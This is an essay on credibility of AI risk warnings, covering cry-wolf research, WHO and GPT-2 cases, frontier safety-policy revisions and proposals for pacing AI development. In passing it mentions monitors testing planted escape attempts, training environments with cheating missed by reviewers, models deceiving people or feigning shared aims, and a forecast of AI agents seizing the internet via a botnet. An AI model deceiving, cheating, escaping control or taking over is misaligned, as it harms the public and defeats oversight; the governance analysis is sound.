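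More concrete conditions for lifting a measure would leave less to be taken on trust. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits to how well their models predict text, and keep to them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, object that developers could game such a limit, but think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. The same reasoning applies to the milestone for lifting the limit. A milestone such as "monitors catch 99 percent of planted escape attempts, in a test designed by outsiders" would be easier to check than "monitoring is adequate", though a company could still train its monitors to pass that test.

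Another option is to give the decision to someone else. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block training and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects disputed judgements and many other problems, but still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

After workers found the corroded reactor lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2002, a special NRC panel drew up a public checklist of what the owner had to fix. The plant stayed shut for two years, until the NRC approved its restart in March 2004, and the NRC then required yearly independent assessments for five more years. Most items on such a list are repairs and inspections, so an AI regulator could write one without the NRC's detailed models of risk. The regulator would have to keep some items secret, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses in a developer's containment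 would help attackers and, if it reached the training data, the models themselves.

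## What false alarms do to later warnings

In the invented example used earlier to set thresholds, about 96 percent of first alarms were false, yet the company was right to respond to all of them. That conclusion assumes people take the fiftieth alarm as seriously as the first. If each false alarm slightly weakens the next response, low triggers may do much more harm together than they seem to individually, because people will have stopped listening by the time they need to take a drastic step.

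Psychologists and weather researchers have been looking for this cry-wolf effect since the 1980s. They have found it fairly reliably in laboratories and much less reliably outside them.

### Laboratory experiments

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) describes threatening volunteers with an electric shock. Three successive warnings led up to it, and the volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. When Breznitz cancelled one threat and announced another, people reacted to the new one with less fear. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. If people outside the laboratory behave the same way, those who respond most readily also waste the most effort on false alarms.

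Laboratory volunteers have little to judge a warning by except whether the last one came true, and feeling fear is different from acting on it. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, studied decisions instead. The fullest account of the experiment is in LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). The analysis covers 354 psychology students, who each decided whether to salt a town's roads on 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money and an unsalted freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the probability of a freeze was at least 20 percent.

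Most of the students received advice from a computer, which told some groups to salt once the probability of freezing reached 10 percent and others only at 20, 30 or 40 percent. Half of these groups also saw the probability itself. The compliance score compares them with students who received no advice. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference, and a higher score means people followed it.

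| Computer advises salt from | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Freezes missed, of 18 | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Students followed the most alarmist advice less than the advice at 20 or 30 percent. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that LeClerc and Joslyn considered this cry-wolf effect moderate. But compliance also fell sharply at 40 percent, where the computer failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezes. A warning system can lose its users by missing too many events as well as by warning too often.

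Some of the low compliance may have been sensible. Advice to salt at a 10 percent probability was too cautious for the prices in the game, so a student who ignored some of it would have saved money. False alarms made up 53 to 68 percent of the warnings, a narrower range than the thresholds suggest, so the experiment cannot show how people treat a system that is usually right.

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had 240 students play 100 rounds of a similar game, in which they could risk losing 100 tokens or pay a fixed price to avoid the risk. Each student had a usual best choice, and the forecast was useful mainly for showing when to depart from it. Bolton and Katok estimate that each additional false alarm lowered the odds that a student would act on the next such forecast by roughly 9 percent if the forecast was a bare recommendation and roughly 5 percent if it included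 the probability. False alarms did not make students less likely to follow a forecast that favoured their usual choice. Students also got better at using the forecasts with practice, which offset much of the loss over the session.

### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, largely because forecasters lack the technology to detect tornadoes more precisely. If the cry-wolf effect matters outside the laboratory, it should appear in how people respond to these warnings.

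In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter used casualty records from 1986 to 2004 to compare places where different shares of tornado warnings had been false. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent, with other conditions held constant. However, they did not observe whether people ignored warnings, so something else about places with many false alarms, such as storms that are harder to see coming, could account for part of the increase.

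In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done in response. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But a county's real false-alarm rate did not predict people's estimates of it. So if false alarms caused the difference, they did so even though people could not accurately report how common they were.

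Perceptions mattered more in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), which surveyed 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions in September 2012 and matched their answers with official warning records. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Their perceptions depended partly on real experience. This supports the idea that errors lead to distrust and distrust leads to inaction, but the evidence for the last step comes from answers about a hypothetical warning, and people often behave differently in a real one.

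*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. It used four surveys of more than 4,000 residents in total of the southeastern United States, where most tornado deaths occur. On average, residents thought 39 percent of warnings were false alarms, while the real figure for their counties was about 87 percent. Their estimates were not correlated with the real rates, and the real rates did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted.

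Lim and colleagues also asked how people respond after a false alarm. About 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess it. Respondents' main feelings were relief and gratitude.

### Why the results differ

In a laboratory, a student sees dozens of forecasts in less than an hour and learns at once whether each was right. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys had about 13 tornado warnings in five years. A warning covers a wide area, and many people never learn whether a tornado touched down elsewhere in it. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public that a warning was false, or why, so people form their own impressions using their own definitions. Some of their interviewees counted any forecast that went wrong as a false alarm, while others thought only of a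 siren going off by accident.

The small number of warnings could also have hidden a modest cry-wolf effect. In a county with 13 warnings and an underlying false-alarm rate of 87 percent, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 9 percentage points in either direction. The standard deviation of the rates in Lim and colleagues' data was about 15 points, so a good part of the difference between counties may have been noise.

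The survey found, oddly, that people who perceive more false alarms take more precautions. The precautions may be the cause, since someone who goes to the basement at every warning has more reason to notice when nothing happens. The survey also covered many kinds of action, including collecting supplies, which is easier than leaving home.

The effect may be much stronger when people must repeatedly do something burdensome and can plainly see that it was unnecessary. In Carnation, Washington, a flood siren sounded falsely eight times. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and waited for residents who had stopped coming. This is only one town, but its siren had the features that reduced compliance in the experiments. It gave an instruction with no probability, and it had no milder setting.

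Even so, most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane say they would do so again, according to research that LeClerc cites. The evidence therefore supports a moderate cry-wolf effect for frequent, blunt instructions with visible results, but nobody knows whether the effect is substantial for rare warnings about grave dangers.

A false alarm can also make people doubt the message that cancels it. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told residents that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to send a correction. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine found that anxiety in Twitter posts outlasted the correction, and that some people did not know whether to believe it. An AI company that has just admitted that a warning was mistaken may have trouble persuading people that it is safe to lift the restrictions.

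### The World Health Organization in 2009 and 2014

False alarms may also change the behaviour of those who issue warnings. The usual example is the World Health Organization (WHO), which declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009 after a new influenza virus appeared in North America that spring. The WHO's six-phase scale measured how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. The declaration nevertheless activated vaccine contracts that several governments had already signed. France ordered 94 million doses and used about 6 million.

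Most patients had a mild illness, and the response drew harsh criticism. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities, including the WHO, of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that some of the WHO's advisers had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain. An independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, who had also studied the 1976 swine flu programme, found no evidence of misconduct, but it faulted the WHO for failing to assess severity consistently and for keeping the names of its emergency committee members secret.

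It is debatable whether the 2009 swine flu warning was a false alarm. The virus spread around the world, and researchers later estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. The WHO was right about the spread, but many people took its warning as a prediction of severity, which its scale did not measure.

In March 2014 Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, soon called the epidemic unprecedented, and a WHO spokesman publicly played this down. In June the charity said the epidemic was out of control. The WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, when almost 1,000 people had died of an eventual total of more than 11,000. An independent panel concluded in 2015 that the WHO had delayed without justification.

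Margaret Chan led the WHO in both 2009 and 2014, and several commentators have suggested that the criticism after 2009 made it hesitant in 2014. The evidence for this is weak because there were other strong reasons for the delay. The WHO had roughly halved its budget for outbreaks and crises. No earlier Ebola outbreak had exceeded about 425 cases, so officials had reason to expect a small one. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press show that staff worried a declaration would anger the affected countries and harm their economies. The WHO also declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, which is hard to reconcile with a general fear of raising alarms.

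A safer conclusion is that officials who expect blame for overreacting will hesitate longer when the only warning they can give is to declare a global emergency. The WHO had no formal step below that, and the 2015 panel recommended an intermediate level for this reason. When governments revised the rules in 2024, they instead added a higher level, called a pandemic emergency.

### GPT-2 and how people remember it

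On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company published only a version about a twelfth of the full size because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called this an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

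OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Two graduate students had also built and published a similar model in August, which made further delay less useful.

OpenAI's temporary hold on GPT-2 was a mild and well-designed response to an ambiguous warning. It had a review date, and OpenAI lifted it in steps, delaying full access to a text generator by nine months. But newspapers reported that the model might be "too dangerous to release", and many later retellings left out the "might". Sceptics have since often cited GPT-2 as proof that AI companies exaggerate, treating a temporary hold, taken under stated uncertainty, as a firm prediction of disaster.

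OpenAI's original warning may have been right about the type of danger but too early in attributing it to this model. OpenAI was concerned about what people might do with such a model, and machine-written spam did become common after much better models arrived. Nobody has measured whether the episode made anyone less responsive to later warnings, so its effect on public trust is plausible but unproven. The episode does suggest that a mild measure can leave a reputation for alarmism if people remember the most frightening description of it.

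### Dismissed warnings at Anthropic

Warnings inside a company usually go to a few specialists, who see many of them. These conditions are closer to those of a laboratory experiment than to those of a county that receives tornado warnings. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, and a person had to judge each flag. By the spring of 2026, before the April freeze, cheating and configuration errors were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. The company later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

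The dismissals look like a cry-wolf effect, which probability matching could explain. In experiments, some people given an unreliable alarm respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be real. If one flag in three is correct, a reviewer who upholds one in three, with no good way to tell correct flags from false ones, would dismiss two thirds of the genuine faults. Other studies cited by LeClerc found that people also respond more slowly to alarms that are often wrong.

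But Anthropic has not published how many of its flags were false or how often reviewers dismissed correct ones, and overload could explain the mistakes just as well. Even with an accurate monitor, reviewers make errors when they are tired or when a colleague who wants to use the environment pressures them. Anthropic could separate these causes by secretly mixing environments with known faults into the queue. If reviewers with the same workload missed more of these environments after a run of false flags, that would suggest they had lost trust in the monitor.

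Besides tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, Anthropic expects to work with environment owners to make the monitors more precise. Stricter criteria make it harder for reviewers to dismiss flags because they distrust the monitors, and more precise monitors would give them less reason for that distrust. If Anthropic only tightened the criteria, reviewers would spend more time on false flags and have more reason to resent them.

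### The charge that warnings are marketing

An AI company can lose credibility before any of its warnings prove false, if people think it profits from warning. A company that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers and investors that the model is very capable. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have led people to accuse it of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour.

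*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a careful version of this charge. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but puts commercial ambition ahead of his concern. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market, while Amodei, its chief executive, was calling for a slower pace. Amodei, he writes, "is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. He expects readers to see Amodei's essay as responsible leadership if they already trust him and as a sales pitch if they don't.

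A profit motive makes a warning less informative, though it doesn't make the warning false. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, and its developer would issue a warning for 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. A warning then raises the probability of danger to about 16 percent. If the developer likes the publicity and issues warnings for 60 percent of harmless models, a warning raises the probability to only about 3 percent. An outsider who suspects the motive but can't measure its effect doesn't know which figure to use.

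The source of a warning seems worth examining. The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects such as fluoride, DDT and birth control pills, with decades of hindsight about which dangers were real. He looked at whether features visible at the start, such as the biases of a warning's main sponsors, separated true warnings from false ones. Most of these warnings were about somebody else's product, though. A company that warns about its own model has mixed motives, since the warning may attract investors but also regulators and lawsuits.

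Warnings are harder to dismiss when the company gives something up to make them. OpenAI paused its own training in August, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Neither step obviously helps a company sell more AI. A sceptic can reply that a leading company loses little from a short delay, or that it may hope for rules that slow its rivals. Independent tests are better because they are evidence about the danger rather than about anyone's sincerity. After Irregular tested Astra, for example, OpenAI's reasons for publicising the model's abilities mattered much less.

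Outside confirmation helps only if people believe the outsiders are independent. Karpf doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would be independent. He expects that if they earned a fifth of what the company's engineers earn, they would eventually apply for jobs there.

### A forecast that people can check

In an essay published in mid-September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is unusually specific for a warning about AI, and the period he gave runs from mid-March to mid-September 2027.

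If no such botnet exists by the end of that period, the warning may still have been correct, though many people will call it a false alarm. Amodei wrote that such a group "could be capable" of this, and a capability can go unused. He also wrote the essay to persuade companies and governments to reduce the misalignment that his forecast assumes. If they succeed, no such botnet will appear, and his forecast will look wrong.

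The same features would let a defender excuse the forecast whatever happened. Amodei gave no probability and did not define taking over the internet. At its peak, the Mirai botnet of 2016 controlled roughly 600,000 devices, far less than the whole internet, and it disrupted major websites.

A version of the forecast that people could score would describe a test. For instance, Amodei might give a 40 percent probability that, by 15 September 2027, agents running the best available model will take over half of a sealed network of 10,000 varied, fully updated computers and hold them for a week against human defenders. An outside group could run this test safely if the containment were good enough. The result would show whether the capability existed by that date, even if better alignment and security had prevented any real attack. It would not show how agents would behave outside the test, so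 a separate forecast would have to cover misalignment.

### Ways to keep credibility

Stating the probability is the best-supported approach. In LeClerc's experiment, adding the probability to advice given at the 20 percent threshold improved both compliance and decisions. Raising the threshold to 30 percent, which cut the false alarms from 29 to 18, had no significant effect on either. In Bolton and Katok's game, when paying to avoid the loss was expensive but justified by the forecast, students who saw only a recommendation paid 62 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for those who saw only the probability and 82 percent for those who saw both.

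Explaining how a warning was derived is a poor substitute for stating the probability behind it. Bolton and Katok told some students how they derived each recommendation from the probability, without revealing the probability, and found little evidence that this helped. An AI company that publishes a long description of how it grades its models, but never says how likely it thinks the danger is, may gain less trust than it expects.

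Stating a probability can discourage precautions when the probability is low, as it would be on the lowest rungs of a ladder. In an earlier version of the salting game, salting was already worthwhile at a 17 to 23 percent chance of a freeze, but at those levels students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only a temperature forecast. If a company announced a 4 percent chance of danger, people might similarly hear "96 percent safe". Adding explicit advice corrected this problem in the experiments, so a warning should give the probability, the recommended measure, and a reason why so small a probability justifies it.

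Graded wording, such as "possible", "likely" and "confirmed", has weaker support. Bolton and Katok cite research showing that people interpret such words very differently. The phrase "cannot rule out" has the same problem. They also cite research showing that adding probability ranges makes interpretations more consistent. The WHO's trouble in 2009 also suggests grading how bad a danger would be separately from how likely it is. This inference is sensible, but it rests on one case and nobody has tested it with AI warnings.

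Announcing an expected false-alarm rate is so far only a proposal. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note for people who run disaster warnings, recommends defining the rate as part of a system's performance measures. The US weather service already calculates its rate but does not actively tell the public. An announcement such as "we expect nine in ten of these alerts to prove unnecessary" would prepare people for the first eight or nine false alarms. But the residents in Lim and colleagues' surveys thought that warnings were far more accurate than they were, and learning the true figure might make some of them stop taking shelter. A company should probably try announcing a rate for internal alerts first, because it can measure the response to them.

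The briefing note also recommends explaining why each false alarm or near miss occurred, and telling the public what remains unknown. A little evidence supports explaining the cause. LeClerc cites a study of car drivers that linked recognising the cause of a false alarm with more tolerance of it. Early explanation is important because trust may be hard to rebuild. In one of LeClerc's experiments, students who were first given inaccurate forecasts did not regain trust when the forecasts improved.

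After each AI alarm, a public review could record what the company knew at the time, how probable it thought the danger was, what it did and what it later learned. OpenAI and Anthropic have published reviews of incidents in which something did go wrong. A review of a precaution that proved unnecessary would be more unusual, and nobody has tested whether it would preserve trust. Someone other than the person who raised the alarm should write it, because that person will want to show that the alarm was reasonable.

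Such a review needs to distinguish a bad warning from a good one that did not come true. If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of danger and none appears, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, since that should happen seven times in ten. But if a tester misread a log or left the model's score out of the calculation, the warning was bad even if the danger later turns out to be real.

If a company states a probability with each warning, others can check whether calling its false alarms "reasonable" has become an excuse. Suppose a company repeatedly announces 30 percent risks, and a fair observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the company is accurate or that it exaggerates and the real risk is 1 percent each time. After one warning fails to come true, the observer should still give a 41 percent chance that the company is accurate, and would be right to forgive the false alarm.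 After ten independent failures in a row, that chance falls to 3 percent, and the observer would be right to ignore the next warning.

Companies issue too few grave warnings to build such a record quickly. They could also publish probabilities for smaller events, such as whether their next model will cross an alert threshold within six months. A good record on those forecasts would be little evidence that a company can estimate very small risks, but it would give outsiders some evidence of whether the company habitually exaggerates.

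## Whether a ladder holds under competition and rapid progress

A company sets its thresholds before it knows what it will have to give up to obey them. When a model reaches one, the company may have customers waiting and rivals close behind, and its staff may have found reasons to think the threshold was set wrongly. Those reasons may be good, but a ladder fails if the company moves every threshold its models are about to cross.

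### Thresholds that move when a model reaches them

In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. It now promises mainly to keep its current protections and report on its models' risks, regardless of what its rivals do. It says it cannot promise to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry if others do not. GovAI notes that security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights used to be a commitment for future models and is now only a recommendation.

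Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also thought its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. Any ladder with a drastic top rung has this problem if the company that makes the finding must also carry out the measure.

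Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, but accepts that the company had given the impression that it was binding itself to pause alone. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the essay was also posted, replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy to him as conditional on what other companies did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regretted the change but thought it more honest to break a commitment openly than to break it silently later. GovAI's reviewers took a similar view, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

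Anthropic's changelog records smaller changes of the same kind. In October 2024 the company decided that a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. In February 2026 the company found it increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and the rewrite that month dropped this threshold.

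Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes. In 2025, for example, it argued that the biological threat came mostly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, much less from the few employees able to steal the weights. Other revisions made the policy stricter. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. Still, outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from an excuse when a threshold changes just as a model approaches it.

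A company could make the difference clearer by adopting a rule for how its policy can change. Anthropic needs its board's approval for a change, but it may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. It could instead delay any relaxation by 90 days and exempt models already in testing from it, while letting stricter rules apply at once. Similarly, under the US Constitution, a change to congressional pay takes effect only after the next election, so members cannot vote themselves an immediate rise. A delay would sometimes keep a bad threshold in force for a few months, which is tolerable if the measure attached to it is mild.

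### What the frameworks commit companies to

Other companies also leave themselves leeway, as Anthropic does. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting passage, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

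Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, for a policy it has since rewritten. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
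| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Some company has already made each of the better commitments reflected in the right-hand column, which undermines the excuse that they are impractical. Governance has the most room for improvement. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a role resembling a dedicated risk executive. Copying other companies' commitments would help least with analysis. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and without such a definition nobody can show that a new threshold is laxer than the old one.

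Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell later whether they kept their commitments.

The scores measure what companies have written down, not how well a commitment would work or whether the company would keep it. The criteria involve a good deal of judgement, and the benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the scorers. A company with a low score may still act on a warning, since OpenAI and Anthropic both imposed measures in 2026 that their frameworks did not clearly require. But a low score does mean that outsiders could not have predicted those measures from the frameworks.

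Some critics respond to moving thresholds by proposing "retroactive" if-then commitments. They ask what a careful person would have promised in 2020 and want companies to honour that promise now. Such a person might well have said that developers should stop if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close. On this argument, companies should pause until safety researchers at least agree on what safeguards are needed and companies have put them in place.

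The argument highlights how far people's idea of an alarming result has shifted. But someone who writes a hypothetical 2020 promise in 2026 can choose conditions that they know models have met. People in 2020 also knew less about which behaviours lead to harm. It would be fairer to use thresholds that companies published, such as Anthropic's from 2023 on self-copying models, and to check whether, at the time of publication, each company would have accepted its later reason for dropping the threshold. A reason such as "this ability turned out not to be dangerous" might pass, but "our rivals did not stop" probably would not, because the companies already had rivals when they published the thresholds.

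### Clauses about what rivals do

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

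OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025. If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The reasoning is sound when a dangerous ability is already available to everyone without restriction, because withholding a second copy then prevents little harm. It is weaker when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, because a second group of misaligned agents can do damage whatever the first group does. A company can also use the clause too freely, since it has to judge its rivals' safeguards from outside and benefits from judging them poor. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risk against one another, their standards could fall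 together.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy works in the opposite direction. The company starts with modest commitments and adds stronger ones depending on its rivals' progress and safeguards. It promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for AI that speeds up research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If instead it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed until it matches them. Whatever the model, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily delay anything. In the common case,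 where several companies are close together and some are careless, neither promise to delay applies, and Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

### Why each company may wait for the other

An invented example shows why the starting point matters. Companies A and B receive the same warning about their next models, and each can hold its model back or proceed. A company that holds back loses 10 units from the delay. If only one proceeds, it takes 40 units of business from the other. Each company that proceeds also adds 30 units of expected harm to both, through accidents, lawsuits and lost public trust.

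| | B holds | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A −10, B −10 | A −80, B +10 |
| **A proceeds** | A +10, B −80 | A −60, B −60 |

If B holds, A gets +10 by proceeding and −10 by holding. If B proceeds, A gets −60 by proceeding and −80 by holding. Either way, A is 20 units better off proceeding, and so is B. Both therefore proceed and lose 60 each, although they would have lost only 10 each if both had held. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else.

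Now suppose each company promises to match the other. The outcome then depends on where they start. If both begin by holding, as under Anthropic's older policies, neither has a reason to change, and each loses 10. If both begin by proceeding, each waits for the other to hold first, and they lose 60. On this reasoning, Anthropic's rewrite weakened its own commitments and also removed a starting point that other companies might have matched.

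Matching works only if the companies can see what their rivals are doing. Suppose A and B have agreed to hold, and B considers proceeding in secret. B gains 10 if A does not notice, but loses 60 if A notices and proceeds too. Keeping the agreement means losing 10, which is the better choice for B whenever A's chance of noticing is above about 29 percent. That threshold is not high, but A has to notice before B's lead becomes decisive.

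Changing the payoffs can also solve the problem. If each company were sure to be fined more than 20 units for proceeding, both would hold. This supports the objection in Karpf (2026), *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that monitoring modelled on banking works only with serious government penalties behind it. Legal liability has a similar effect. A company that bore more than 50 units of the harm it caused, instead of 30, would hold voluntarily. Amodei wants federal AI law to leave existing liability intact, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees, though neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz thinks liability is enough by itself.

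Real companies do not always behave like those in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August 2026 without an agreement. Amodei thinks good practice can spread through what he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Investors may reward caution too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its November delay. If holding brought a company more than 20 units in reputation, the dilemma would disappear.

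But one day's share price is weak evidence, and these pauses were short, so the companies risked losing little business. Mowshowitz also objects that a company has to stay near the front to lead a race to the top, and that staying there encourages everyone else to build more powerful models faster. Voluntary matching has so far worked for measures that delay companies by a few weeks. The table describes longer holds better than short ones, because a rival can take more business in a year than in two weeks.

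### Slowing the whole industry

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Both events show that people inside the companies feel caught in something like the dilemma above. Neither changes the payoffs, because without a binding agreement a company can still proceed when a rival holds back. Competition law may also make companies wary of agreeing with each other to produce less, which is another reason to involve the government.

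The letter did not specify a mechanism. A week later the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four, for the government to impose on every US frontier company. (The AI Futures Project is a research group that forecasts AI progress.)

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies may use their computers only to serve outside customers | Also stops safety research |
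| Shares of computing | For example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Capability research may pass as safety research |
| Older models for AI research | Companies may use only models that finished training at least, say, 9 months earlier | Auditors must recognise AI research when they see it |
| Risk limit | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government sets a maximum | Estimates are subjective and open to pressure |

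Only the risk limit works like a ladder, because how strict it is depends on the evidence about danger. The AI Futures Project considered a risk limit the best option if done well, but also the hardest to do well. Its example was a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, and it noted that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours.

The other proposals are somewhat less precise but easier to check. An auditor can measure what share of a company's computers runs customers' requests without having to judge whether a model is dangerous. To stop companies passing off capability research as safety research, the second proposal requires them to publish the results and most of the code, so any company advancing its models this way would also help its competitors. Companies could still have outside firms generate training data for them and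 count the work as serving customers, so the proposal also bans them from buying such data.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed capping capability research at a set share of each company's computing. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the period when AI rapidly improves itself by about a year, but think this would most likely not be enough. They would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

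All of these rules depend on knowing how companies use their computers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors. He therefore proposes starting with regular reports of how each company uses its computing power, checked by independent auditors. In the two-company example, such reports would raise the chance of noticing a breach. Requiring them is also easy to reverse and does not stop any work, so a government could do it on weak evidence.

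A US rule leaves Chinese companies free to continue. The AI Futures Project estimated the American lead at 4 to 8 months, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts more weight on computing power, where he estimates that the United States has an advantage of about nine to one. As AI takes over more research, that advantage becomes a larger research workforce. Both estimates support a slowdown of some months, but not an open-ended one without China. A slowdown might protect the lead only if companies used the time to secure their models against Chinese theft.

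### When the danger moves faster than the response

Suppose a company needs three weeks to evaluate a warning and three more to put a measure in place, and its models reach a new trigger every 12 weeks. The company finishes each response with six weeks to spare. If progress doubles in speed, it finishes just as the next trigger arrives. If progress doubles again, the models pass two more triggers by the time the first measure is ready, and the company is responding to a model that no longer represents its current ones.

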